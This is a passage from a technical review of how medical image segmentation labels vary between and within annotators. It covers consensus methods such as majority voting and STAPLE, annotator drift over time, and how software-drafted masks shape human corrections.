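Written rules helped the two annotators in Lausanne agree more closely, but their masks still differed. Such differences are a problem for any project in which several experts label the same scan, because most training methods need a single mask per scan. Teams therefore merge the masks by a vote, an algorithm or a discussion, and the choice of method can move the boundary by millimetres.

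### Bias and consistency

Vincent, Gros and Cohen-Adad (2021), in *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty*, measure how an annotator differs from the rest of a panel. They count the voxels that the annotator marks in each scan and subtract the number in a majority vote of all the annotators. With $M$ scans, and with $n_m$ and $c_m$ for the annotator's count and the consensus count in scan $m$, they define

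$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(n_m - c_m), \qquad \text{consistency} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(n_m - c_m - \text{bias})^2}.$$

Consistency is the standard deviation of an annotator's differences from the consensus, so a low value means a steady annotator. If one annotator's liver volumes are 50, 60 and 70 ml above the consensus on three scans, the bias is +60 ml and the consistency is 8 ml. A colleague whose volumes are 70 ml below the consensus, equal to it and 70 ml above it has a bias of 0 and a consistency of 57 ml. Subtracting 60 ml would nearly correct the steady annotator's volumes, but only averaging over more labels would help with the colleague's errors.

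These two numbers estimate the offset $b$ and the typical size of the error $e_i$ from the earlier volume formula, but they use the consensus in place of the unknown volume $V$. If the whole panel draws the boundary 1 mm too wide, everyone's measured bias is near zero. Both measures also ignore position, so a mask of the right size in the wrong place has no measured bias, as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge.

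They applied the measures to two public MRI datasets. In one, seven annotators from three centres had outlined the brain lesions of 15 people with multiple sclerosis (MS). In the other, four annotators, each from a different centre, had outlined the grey matter in 40 spinal cords. On a plot of bias against consistency, the seven MS annotators fell into three clusters that matched their centres exactly. The middles of the clusters lay 21,000 to 47,000 voxels apart, and no cluster had a radius above 12,000. The annotators were juniors trained by senior colleagues at their own centre, which probably explains their shared habits. But one of the three clusters is a single person, so the evidence that colleagues annotate alike comes from six people at two centres.

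Vincent and colleagues then trained a separate U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on each annotator's masks. They measured each network's uncertainty by how much its outputs varied across ten randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled versions of each test image. Networks trained on masks from annotators with a higher bias were more uncertain. Bias accounted for 60% of the variation in uncertainty for MS lesions and 93% for grey matter, although the second figure comes from only four annotators. The partial-volume effect may be the reason, because wide outlines include edge voxels with varying shares of lesion, which look less alike than voxels of pure lesion. Bias had almost no relation to the networks' Dice scores against their own annotator's masks, so the networks reproduced a wide style about as well as a narrow one.

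A network trained on the majority vote of all seven MS annotators was 30% less uncertain than the average single-annotator network and reached a Dice of 0.52, compared with 0.42. Networks trained on votes within one centre improved less, with Dice scores of 0.47 and 0.46, and were about as uncertain as the single-annotator networks. Vincent and colleagues suggest that biases from different centres partly cancel, while annotators with the same habits can't correct each other. Each network was scored against its own kind of label, so the higher Dice means that the pooled label is easier to reproduce, but not necessarily closer to the real lesions. The test set held only four or five patients.

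### Disagreement over edges and over existence

Two annotators can agree that there is a lesion but draw its edge differently, or one can mark a lesion where the other sees none. An average Dice score does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

Differences in where the LiMT radiologists drew the edge could explain both of their agreement scores before merging, 96.15% for the liver and 88.46% for lesions. If the liver is modelled as a sphere, two contours 1.8 mm apart give a Dice score of about 96%, and the same gap around a lesion of 23 mm radius gives about 88%. The shared machine draft can hardly have raised the lesion score, because its tumour masks overlapped the clinicians' by less than 10%.

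In *TriALS*, the two radiologists' all-or-nothing agreement on scans without contrast agent also appeared in the portal venous phase, when lesions are usually easy to see. Their Dice averaged 0.742 on 16 portal venous scans, with a standard deviation of 0.443, about what twelve scans near 1 and four near 0 would produce. According to the paper, they either agreed perfectly or disagreed completely about whether a lesion was visible. Hand-drawn outlines of small lesions rarely match almost perfectly, so the two may have started from a shared machine draft, as the benchmark's main annotators did.

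The paper also treats the lesions one radiologist marked as the reference and calculates the other radiologist's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the other radiologist's marked lesions that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference lesions that the other radiologist found.

| Scan phase | Dice | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal venous | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.946 |
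| Without contrast agent | 0.574 | 0.333 | 0.769 |

If each matched lesion counts once for each radiologist, the matches make up 76.9% of one radiologist's lesions and 33.3% of the other's. One radiologist therefore marked about 2.3 times as many lesions as the other on the scans without contrast agent, compared with 1.14 times as many in the portal venous phase. This looks like a difference in how much evidence each radiologist needs before marking a lesion, which is also an annotation style.

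Geshvadi, So and colleagues (2025), in *When Experts Disagree*, examined who is right in such cases. Two experts outlined the vessels in 66 X-ray images of brain arteries. The team then circled one region in each of 100 image patches and asked 11 raters, including the two experts, whether it showed a vessel. Raters said yes to 90% of the regions that both experts had marked, 76% of those that only the first had marked, and 84% of those that only the second had marked. Each expert had apparently overlooked vessels that the other found, so keeping only the vessels that both had marked would remove many real ones. But raters also said yes to about a third of the regions that neither had marked, and a circle around a faint line may encourage that answer.

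### Vote, union and intersection

The simplest merging rules count how many annotators marked each voxel. Three annotators might draw the liver's boundary at −1, 0 and +2 mm along a line perpendicular to its surface, with positive values further out.

The intersection keeps only the voxels that all three experts marked, so its boundary is at −1 mm. The union keeps every voxel that at least one expert marked, so its boundary is at +2 mm. A majority vote keeps voxels that at least two experts marked, which puts its boundary at 0 mm, the middle contour. On the ball-shaped liver, the intersection would measure 1,437 ml, the union 1,630 ml and the majority vote 1,499 ml.

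Now the annotator who draws at +2 leaves the project, and someone who draws at −1 takes over.

| Merging rule | Panel at −1, 0, +2 | Panel at −1, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | −1 | −1 |
| Majority vote | 0 | −1 |
| Union | +2 | 0 |

The majority boundary moves from 0 to −1, so the mask for the same scan of the ball-shaped liver shrinks by 62 ml, which is annotation shift even though nobody has changed their style.

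The majority vote ignores how far out an extreme annotator goes. If the third person had drawn at +5 instead of +2, the majority would have stayed at 0 and the union would have moved to +5. The majority depends on how many people draw on each side. In the MS dataset, four of the seven annotators came from one centre, so whenever those four agree, the other three have no influence on the label. Vincent and colleagues therefore suggest that future studies consider weighting votes by centre.

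The main argument for a consensus is that it averages out random error. If three unbiased annotators place each part of the boundary with independent, normally distributed errors of 1 mm, the majority contour has an error of 0.67 mm. With five annotators, the error falls to 0.54 mm. A majority vote also corrects slips, such as a top slice that one of the three forgot to mark. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a recommendation from European radiology and cancer research organisations, advises combining as many manual segmentations as possible for this reason.

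Union and intersection turn the same random errors into systematic bias. With three unbiased annotators, the outermost contour lies on average 0.85 mm too far out and the innermost 0.85 mm too far in. For the ball, the union would be about 54 ml too large. The bias grows with more annotators, reaching an average of 1.16 mm with five.

An even number of annotators can produce tied votes. Four contours at −1, 0, +2 and +3 give a boundary at +2 if half the votes are enough and at 0 if the rule requires more than half. Vincent and colleagues count half as enough, which favours wider masks for their four spinal cord annotators. With only two annotators, accepting ties gives the union of the masks and rejecting them gives the intersection. In *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025), a collection of skin lesion photographs, 2,130 of the 2,394 images with more than one mask have exactly two.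 In about 10% of the 2,394 images, the masks overlap with an average Dice below 0.5, so the treatment of ties can determine much of the label.

Under majority voting, disagreement about whether a lesion exists can also move its boundary. Suppose three of five radiologists outline a lesion with edges at −1, 0 and +2 mm, and the other two see nothing there. Those two count as votes against every voxel, so a voxel needs the votes of all three others to be included. The lesion stays in the label but shrinks to the smallest outline, at −1 mm.

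*Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* (Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that avoids this. For each connected region, it searches for the mask with the smallest average squared distance to the annotators' masks, using a distance based on overlap. If the method keeps a region, annotators who left it empty don't affect its shape. The resulting masks were nearly the same size as majority-vote masks for the prostate but 16% to 19% larger for MS lesions, where annotators disagree more.

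### STAPLE

Voting gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) introduced an algorithm that estimates the mask and each annotator's reliability together. The algorithm became the most widely used alternative to voting.

STAPLE describes annotator $k$ by sensitivity $p_k$, the probability of marking a voxel that truly belongs to the structure, and specificity $q_k$, the probability of not marking a voxel that doesn't. The prior $w$ is the probability that a voxel belongs to the structure before the marks are considered. The algorithm starts from guesses for $p_k$ and $q_k$ and alternates between two steps.

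The estimation step takes each voxel $n$ in turn. Write $I_n$ for the annotators who marked it and $O_n$ for those who left it out. At their current reliability, they would produce this pattern of marks with probability $g_n$ if the voxel belongs to the structure and $h_n$ if it doesn't:

$$g_n = \prod_{k\in I_n} p_k \prod_{k\in O_n}(1-p_k), \qquad h_n = \prod_{k\in I_n}(1-q_k) \prod_{k\in O_n} q_k$$

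Combining these with the prior gives the probability $u_n$ that the voxel belongs to the structure:

$$u_n = \frac{w\,g_n}{w\,g_n + (1-w)\,h_n}$$

The maximisation step then updates each annotator's reliability by comparing their marks with these probabilities. With $R_k$ for the set of voxels that annotator $k$ marked, the new values are

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{n\in R_k} u_n}{\sum_n u_n}, \qquad q_k = \frac{\sum_{n\notin R_k} (1-u_n)}{\sum_n (1-u_n)}.$$

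The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, and the mask usually consists of the voxels with $u_n$ above 0.5. Some teams use a stricter cut-off, which can shrink the mask but not enlarge it. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* uses 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* uses 0.999.

Taking logarithms of the estimation step turns it into a weighted vote:

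$$\ln\frac{u_n}{1-u_n} = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + \sum_{k\in I_n}\ln\frac{p_k}{1-q_k} + \sum_{k\in O_n}\ln\frac{1-p_k}{q_k}$$

Each mark raises the sum and each omission lowers it. If three annotators all have $p = q = 0.95$ and the prior is one half, a mark adds 2.94 and an omission subtracts 2.94, so the consensus is an ordinary majority vote.

### Why the background matters to STAPLE

Specificity depends on how much of the scan lies outside the organ. If an annotator wrongly marks 70 ml, the specificity is 0.95 when the image contains 1.4 litres of background. It rises to 0.999 when the image contains 70 litres, as a whole abdominal scan can, because every voxel of air, bone and bowel counts as a correct omission. At that specificity, a mark adds 6.86 to the log-odds and an omission still subtracts only 3.0, so one mark outweighs two omissions and the majority vote becomes a union of the annotators'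 marks.

Hamzaoui and colleagues prove this effect in general. For a version of STAPLE that produces a yes-or-no mask directly and has no prior, the result approaches the union of all the masks as the background grows. For the usual version, the outcome depends on the prior. If $m$ annotators marked a voxel and the image has $N$ voxels, the logarithm above grows roughly as

$$(m - \alpha)\ln N,$$

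where $\alpha$ is 0 for a prior of one half and 1 for a prior equal to the average share of the image that the annotators marked. In a large enough image, a single mark is sufficient in the first case. In the second, two marks are sufficient, whether the panel has three members or seven.

The three contours at −1, 0 and +2 mm confirm this. For the ball-shaped liver with a prior of one half, repeating the two steps until the result stops changing puts the boundary at 0 mm if the image is a 10-litre box around the liver. If the image is a whole scan of 40 by 40 by 45 cm (72 litres), the boundary moves to +2 mm and the mask grows by 130 ml. With the average-share prior, the boundary stays at 0 mm in both images.

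Hamzaoui and colleagues also measured how much larger STAPLE masks are in practice. The table compares the binary version of STAPLE with a majority vote. It also compares the usual version with the average of the annotators' masks, both thresholded at 0.5.

| Structure | Annotators | Yes-or-no STAPLE | Usual STAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, inner zone | 5 | +22% | +11% |
| MS lesions | 7 | +151% | +68% |
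| Spinal cord | 4 | +11% | +5.7% |
| Spinal cord grey matter | 4 | +47% | +19% |

The choice of consensus rule also changes how accurate the annotators appear. On average, MS annotators marked 82% of a lesion when the majority vote defined it and 27% when the binary STAPLE mask did.

Vincent and colleagues, however, mention that majority voting gave larger masks than STAPLE in preliminary experiments on the same MS data. They cropped their images for training, and a tighter crop, another prior or a stricter cut-off might explain the difference, but they give too little detail to tell. *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters*, which merged outlines of the heart's left ventricle slice by slice, reports that the size of the background made no difference. This is consistent with the formula, since the three-contour example is just as stable under the average-share prior. STAPLE is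 sensitive to the size of the background, but how sensitive depends on settings that papers often leave out. Hamzaoui and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the size of the box on which they ran STAPLE.

STAPLE may also fail to estimate reliability in any useful way. *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (Van Leemput and Sabuncu, 2014) shows that with many annotators, or when the calculation includes the regions on which everyone agrees, STAPLE reduces to thresholding the average of the masks. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested this on synthetic shapes. With seven or more simulated annotators, STAPLE's mask matched a thresholded average at a Dice above 0.99. The threshold fell as low as about 0.32, which three votes out of seven would pass even though a majority needs four.

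Scores in these tests were lowest for small structures. When the shape filled 5% of the image, STAPLE had a Dice score of 0.281 against the true shape and majority voting had 0.841. At 0.5%, the scores were 0.046 and 0.556. STAPLE also gave different answers from different starting values, and 95% of the starts led to a worse solution than the best one available. For panels of up to ten annotators, He recommends majority voting. For anyone who still uses STAPLE, He recommends trying several starting values and removing voxels on which everyone agrees. STAPLE's drop on small shapes is larger than any in the real data above, and it may partly reflect how He simulated the annotators. The recommendation still seems sound for liver lesions, which often fill far less than 0.5% of a scan.

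### Senior experts and joint discussion

Many projects settle disagreements by asking a senior expert. In *TriALS*, a second annotator reviewed every mask, and a consultant with more than ten years' experience decided the cases on which the two disagreed. If the juniors draw the boundary at −1 and +2, it moves to wherever the consultant would put it, which is probably but not necessarily between them. If both draw it at +2, the consultant may never see the case, and the boundary stays there. The finished label therefore has the juniors' style where they agree and the consultant's style where they don't. Relying on the consultant is reasonable for deciding whether a faint spot is a lesion, because experience should help. But the disputed areas are not averaged, so the label includes any bias the consultant has.

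A joint discussion doesn't shift masks in a fixed direction either. The LiMT panel, which reviewed unclear regions together after its vote, consisted of two radiologists with more than 20 years' experience and three with 8 to 10. Discussion lets people explain what they saw, which a vote doesn't allow, and someone who missed a lesion can correct the mistake. The result may also lean towards the view of the most senior or most persuasive person. Agreement rose after the review, as expected among people who had just conferred, but this doesn't show that the masks moved closer to the anatomy. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the joint review made the masks larger or smaller, so nobody can correct for its effect later.

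Merging can add lesions to a label that aren't visible in the image. *TriALS* used STAPLE to merge masks from four phases of the same examination into one label for the scan without contrast agent. The label included lesions that were visible in at least two phases, and a consultant checked the result. Total lesion volume was 24%, 29% and 45% higher at three hospitals than when radiologists marked that scan alone. These labels suit a benchmark that tests whether software can find hidden lesions, but a model trained on them learns to mark places where a radiologist looking at the same scan would mark nothing.

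### Scoring models without a single label

A consensus label also hides how much the annotators disagreed. Contours at −1, 0 and +2 mm produce the same majority mask as three contours at 0, although the first panel disagreed over a 3 mm band. Either mask trains a model to put a firm edge at 0. If the partial-volume effect blurs the band, that edge is more certain than the image justifies.

*Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) describes a contest that kept the disagreement between radiologists in its scoring. The organisers collected 90 contrast-enhanced CT scans from a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. TotalSegmentator drafted masks of the liver, kidneys and pancreas, and three radiologists corrected them separately, following the same written rules. Teams received 20 scans for training, all from patients with few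 cysts and no disease that altered the organs' outlines. The final test used 60 scans, 23 of which showed many cysts, metastases or other abnormalities.

For each organ, the organisers divided the scan into three regions. The consensus foreground contains the voxels that all three radiologists marked, the consensus background contains those that none of them marked, and the dissensus region contains the rest. The organisers calculated Dice only in the two consensus regions, so a model lost no points for its predictions where the radiologists disagreed. If the radiologists' contours were at −1, 0 and +2, any model boundary between −1 and +2 would get a perfect Dice. On the ball-shaped liver, two models with perfect Dice could differ by 193 ml.

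Separate scores covered part of that gap. One compared each model's predicted volume with a bell curve fitted to the three radiologists' volumes. Another measured calibration, which is whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The organisers calculated calibration against each radiologist separately and averaged the three results.

Wherever all three radiologists left TotalSegmentator's draft unchanged, its boundary counts as human consensus. The dissensus region is therefore probably narrower than it would be if the radiologists had drawn the masks from scratch.

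The seven teams used the three sets of labels in different ways. The Dice scores are averages over the three organs, and a lower volume error is better.

| Team | Labels for training | Dice | Volume error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedIG | STAPLE consensus | 94.57% | 8.1 ml |
| PrAEcision | All three sets, plus four public datasets | 93.29% | 10.4 ml |
| DLAI | All three sets | 92.72% | 12.6 ml |
| BreizhSeg | Each set separately and all combined | 92.60% | 12.3 ml |
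| BCNAIM | One model per radiologist | 90.52% | 9.7 ml |
| PredictED | Majority vote | 85.79% | 25.9 ml |
| CAI4CAI | All three sets | 84.98% | 12.8 ml |

BreizhSeg had the best calibration, which may have been helped by its adapting TotalSegmentator, the program that produced the radiologists' drafts. MedIG ranked first on the other measures, but its lead over PrAEcision and BreizhSeg was not statistically significant on any of them. MedIG scored 96.51% on scans like those in the training set and 90.55% on the 23 difficult scans, so unfamiliar anatomy lowered its score by more than the gap between the top four teams.

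These results don't settle which merging rule is best. The team that used STAPLE labels won, and PredictED, which used majority-vote labels, came close to last. But PredictED also trained on single slices instead of 3D blocks, which the organisers consider the likely reason for its low score. Because the three radiologists corrected the same draft, STAPLE and a majority vote may also have produced nearly the same masks. Four of the five teams that didn't merge the masks finished between the two that did, so keeping the radiologists' versions separate brought no clear gain or loss in Dice, at least under a score that ignores the places where those versions differ.

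## How one annotator's or team's labels drift over time

The merging rules above treat each annotator's style as fixed. In practice people's habits change, and so do the instructions and the software they work with. The earlier volume formula can allow for this if the offset depends on the date $t$:

$$V_i(t) = V + b_i(t) + e_i(t)$$

Drift is a change in an annotator's offset $b_i(t)$, which shifts all later labels in the same direction, while $e_i(t)$ remains random error. A team drifts when its members' average offset changes.

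Distinguishing drift from random error requires repeated labels of several images. Suppose an annotator whose random error has a standard deviation of 40 ml outlines the same 20 livers in January and December. With random error alone, the 20 differences between rounds would have a standard deviation of about 57 ml ($40\sqrt{2}$), and their average would have a standard error of about 13 ml. An average difference of +60 ml would suggest drift, while +10 ml could easily be noise. With only six livers, the average difference would have to reach about 60 ml, or 4% of a 1,500 ml liver, to be statistically significant.

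### Within a reading session

The fastest changes in an annotator's labels happen within a few hours. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2015) re-analysed six experiments in which 8 to 22 people each read 27 to 100 cases in one session. Time per case fell in every experiment, by 9% to 23%. Over 100 chest X-rays, 60 X-rays of possible fractures and 100 chest CT scans, readers also caught fewer of the abnormal cases or correctly identified more of the normal ones. Detection did not change in this way in the shorter mammography sessions of 27 or 50 cases.

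Either change means that readers called fewer images abnormal as the session went on. They seem to have wanted more evidence before marking something, rather than becoming careless, which would probably have increased both kinds of mistake. The two *TriALS* radiologists also differed in how much evidence they wanted. The test sets held more lesions than ordinary work does, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in routine practice.

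A group of readers can raise more false alarms over a single morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, where the share of normal cases that readers correctly cleared fell from 82.7% to 71.7% between early and late morning. If different radiologists read at different hours, part of that drop could come from differences between them.

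Mou and colleagues study software that either classifies an image or refers it to a human expert, so they needed examples of experts whose accuracy changes. They looked at 2,571 online workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "ship". Eighteen workers lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of their session, and nine of those had passed the dataset's attention checks. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and if everyone had worked at that level throughout, chance would have produced only one or two such drops. Most of the eighteen therefore probably did become less accurate, but more than 99% of the workers showed no drop of that size.

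Three of the eighteen annotators served as models for simulated experts. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These curves show lapses of attention, which cause scattered errors, rather than style drift, in which the errors go in the same direction.

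For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues used a weekly pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts resembled the final, supervised reports less and less over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that weakened towards the end of the week. Mou and colleagues enlarged these swings because, at a realistic size, they were too small to change the software's decisions about whom to ask. The resulting curves are a stress test and are little evidence of how much real radiologists drift.

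The previous image can also influence the next label. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators are more likely to assign a label they have used recently, especially if they work through the objects one class at a time, but it gives no measurements of this effect. In liver annotation, the effect might come through the display, because an annotator who keeps the last patient's grey window draws the next liver's edge at a different density. In the earlier example, the choice between 5 HU and 60 HU made a difference of about 41 ml on 5 mm slices.

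Session effects are most harmful when the order of the cases isn't random. If an annotator always outlines one hospital's scans in the morning and another's in the afternoon, any change in their outlining during the day becomes a difference between the hospitals' labels. If the cases are shuffled, the same change only adds noise.

### Over months and years

Some teams have asked one person to trace the same scans again after a long gap. Hashempour, Tuulari and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Approach for Manual Segmentation of the Amygdala and Hippocampus*, did this for two small structures in newborn brains. Billot, Bocchetta and colleagues (2020), in *Automated segmentation of the hypothalamus and associated subunits in brain MRI*, had an expert wait four years before retracing the hypothalamus, which is smaller than 1 ml.

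| Source | Scans | Gap | Dice between the same person's tracings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashempour and colleagues | 6 | 1 month | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Hashempour and colleagues | 6 others | 6 months | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Billot and colleagues | 10 | 4 years | 0.89 |

Agreement hardly fell as the time between labeling sessions grew, although the studies covered different structures and people. After four years, the hypothalamus expert still agreed better with their own old tracings than with a trainee they had taught (expert-trainee Dice 0.75). This suggests that a person's labeling style can last for years.

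However, Dice doesn't measure the direction of a change, so the expert would also have scored 0.89 if the new outlines had drifted to be 20% smaller than the old ones and entirely inside them.

An annotator's labels probably change most early in a project, while the annotator is still learning. Mou and colleagues model one of their simulated experts with the power law of practice, under which improvement is fast at first and then slows. If an annotator's offset shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ livers, an offset of 60 ml on the first liver would be 19 ml on the tenth and 6 ml on the hundredth. The first few dozen masks would then follow a different standard from the rest. In a dataset that lists its scans in order of labelling, this change would follow the scan order but be easy to miss.

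Teams can also drift through teaching. *Automated White Matter Hyperintensity Segmentation Using Bayesian Model Selection* (Fiford, Sudre and colleagues, 2020) describes four raters who outlined bright spots in the white matter of 60 brains. Rater 1 wrote the protocol and trained raters 2 and 3, and rater 2 trained rater 4. Rater 3's masks matched rater 1's with a median Dice of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for rater 2 and 0.89 for rater 4, who both tended to draw the spots slightly too large. Rater 4 may have picked up this habit from rater 2, but four raters are weak evidence, and rater 4's median volume was the lowest. The project limited the risk by testing every new rater against rater 1 and requiring an average volume difference below 15%. If trainees had only needed to match their own teacher, two differences of 15% in the same direction could have left rater 4 about 32% away from rater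 1.

### Why a high correlation can hide a shift

Repeat studies usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between patients. For one annotator's repeated volumes, two versions are common:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

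Here $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between patients, $\sigma_T^2$ the variance between rounds of labelling and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the random error. If labels in the second round are on average $D$ higher than in the first, $\sigma_T^2$ is $D^2/2$. The consistency version leaves out $\sigma_T^2$, so a constant shift between rounds does not affect it.

Suppose liver volumes vary between patients with a standard deviation of 300 ml, and the annotator's second pass makes every labelled volume exactly 60 ml larger than the first. Then $\sigma_P^2$ is 90,000 and $\sigma_T^2$ is 1,800, and the agreement version is 90,000/91,800, or 0.98. The table compares this case with others.

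| Shift between rounds | Random error | ICC for agreement | ICC for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ml | 40 ml | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 60 ml | 0 ml | 0.980 | 1 |
| 60 ml | 40 ml | 0.964 | 0.983 |
| 140 ml | 0 ml | 0.902 | 1 |

An annotator with ordinary noise and no drift gets almost the same agreement score as one who has shifted every liver volume by 60 ml. Researchers often call scores above 0.9 excellent, and a shift of 140 ml, more than 9% of a typical liver's volume, would still score above 0.9. The score also depends on how much liver volume varies among the patients. In a group where it varies by only 100 ml, the same 60 ml shift would lower the score to 0.85.

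Fiford and colleagues' data may contain a real case of drift. Rater 1 outlined the spots in all 60 brains twice, with an ICC of 0.976 and a median Dice of 0.91. Yet the median volume fell 7%, from 5.70 ml on the first pass to 5.31 ml on the second. Along the edges of spots marked both times, the second pass left out a median of 149 voxels that the first had included and added only 35. At 3.7 mm³ per voxel, that is about 0.55 ml lost and 0.13 ml gained, a net loss close to the whole drop in the median. The difference in volume was not statistically significant ($p = 0.4$), so it may not be drift, but the ICC would have been excellent whether or not it was.

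Raters can also agree well on a structure's volume but poorly on its position. When Hashempour and colleagues compared their main rater with two less experienced ones, the ICC for amygdala volume was at least 0.92, but Dice was only 0.52 to 0.55. They attribute the low overlap to a systematic difference in where the raters placed the amygdala.

A more useful measure of drift is the average signed difference between rounds, with its standard error, as in the January and December example. A Bland–Altman plot, which plots each difference against the average of the two measurements, also shows whether the shift grows with organ size.

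### Drift through the software that drafts the masks

When a team starts correcting a program's drafts instead of drawing by hand, its labels can change abruptly. Chlebus, Meine and colleagues (2019) studied this on liver MRI from a hospital in Dresden in *Reducing inter-observer variability and interaction time of MR liver volumetry*. They trained a network on 62 patients and tested it on 21 others. A radiologist and two trainees outlined the 21 livers by hand, which took about 10 minutes each. Another trainee and a radiology assistant corrected the network's drafts instead, which took about 2 minutes each. Chlebus and colleagues compared all the resulting liver volumes with those from careful reference outlines.

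Volume errors differed between people by an average of 2.75% for hand-drawn masks and 0.69% for corrected ones, a drop of three quarters. The average error against the reference fell much less, from 4.7% to 3.3%. These figures ignore whether a mask was too large or too small, so two people who erred by 5% in opposite directions would count as agreeing perfectly.

Accuracy improved far less than agreement, and the gain in accuracy depends heavily on one patient. All three people who drew by hand left out a large lesion in that patient's liver, and each was about 22% off. The corrected masks included the lesion, as the reference did. Without this patient, the average error is 3.8% for hand-drawn masks and 3.5% for corrected ones, based on the errors that Chlebus and colleagues list for each patient.

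In another patient, both correctors ended up exactly 7.73% away from the reference, probably because both left the software's draft unchanged. The three people who drew by hand were off by 3.1%, 0.2% and 2.4%. On average, the trainee changed only 38% of the slices in each draft and the assistant 25%.

This experiment can't fully separate the truth from the software's style. The network learned from outlines by the same team that made the reference, so its style largely matches the reference's. The assistant, the only corrector whose masks were significantly better than the drafts, had also helped draw the reference. Different people worked in each group, so some of the difference between groups may come from the people.

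More recent experiments come closer to an answer by varying the quality of the draft. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, used scans from bladder cancer treatment, where a program transfers the outline of the region to be irradiated from one scan to a later one. They picked 13 stretches of the outline where two programs disagreed by more than 5 mm and used nearby landmarks, such as the pelvic bones, to establish the right position. Thirteen physicians then corrected the drafts without knowing which program had made them.

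In 151 of 169 comparisons, the draft that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. Physicians did notice the bad drafts, and in 119 cases they moved them further than the good ones, but not far enough. On average,

$$\text{error after correction} \approx 0.70 \times \text{error before correction}.$$

The factor ranged from 0.43 for the physician who corrected most to 1.03 for one who made no correction on average. It was about 0.12 to 0.13 lower for physicians with more than two years of contouring experience than for beginners. Merging all the corrected outlines with STAPLE gave a factor of 0.62, which was not significantly better, because the physicians' outlines shared the draft's error.

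If the same factor applied to the ball-shaped liver, a draft 1 mm too wide would leave masks 0.7 mm too wide, or about 45 ml too large. The factor for livers could well be smaller, because Guberina and colleagues chose places where at least one program was badly wrong, and because the edge of a treatment region is harder to see than most of the liver's surface.

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, found a case in which agreement rose but accuracy fell. Two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand and later corrected a commercial program's drafts. The table gives their Dice scores for the prostate. The reference came from a panel of three other experts.

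| Comparison | Drawn by hand | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|
| One oncologist with the other | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist with own repeat | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Second oncologist with own repeat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| First oncologist with the reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist with the reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The raw drafts scored 0.74 against the reference, so the corrections improved them but did not make them as accurate as the outlines the oncologists drew by hand. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, corrected drafts were about as accurate as hand-drawn outlines or slightly better. Arjmandi and colleagues note that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted the drafts as good enough for treatment. Whether or not they did, the labels are the same, and a model trained on them would learn the program's way of outlining the prostate.

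For livers, this suggests that drafts do little harm where fat makes the edge obvious, and more at the hilum and the vena cava, where the annotator has to choose a convention and the draft already follows one. Many studies of drafting tools couldn't detect this harm. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, describes one that had eight oncologists correct draft outlines of throat tumours and assessed their agreement without a reference outline.

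Annotators who heavily edit a software's suggestions may still be influenced by them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling segments of ambiguous video accepted 24.2% of the software's suggestions unchanged, moved the boundaries of 64.7%, and deleted none. The paper notes that people may still be adjusting the software's structure instead of building their own. Similarly, an annotator labelling liver lesions could trim the edge of every suggested lesion without asking whether it is a lesion.

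The measured benefit of a tool also depends on whose labels count as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports on 51 people who judged 50 images from an osteoarthritis study with and without AI help. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, measured against the original labels. In a new, independent set of radiologists' labels, 23 of the images were classed as ambiguous, and on the other 27 the gain was 1.5 points. Part of the drop may come from removing the hard images.

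In *Reducing manual workload in CT and MRI annotation* (2026), however, models trained on masks made with Segment Anything Model 2, a general-purpose segmentation program, did about as well as models trained on reference masks. Their median Dice scores were 77.3% against 77.0% for liver tumours and 98.5% against 98.7% for thigh bones. This suggests that a good drafting tool doesn't have to ruin the labels, though a small shift in size is possible even when Dice scores are about equal.

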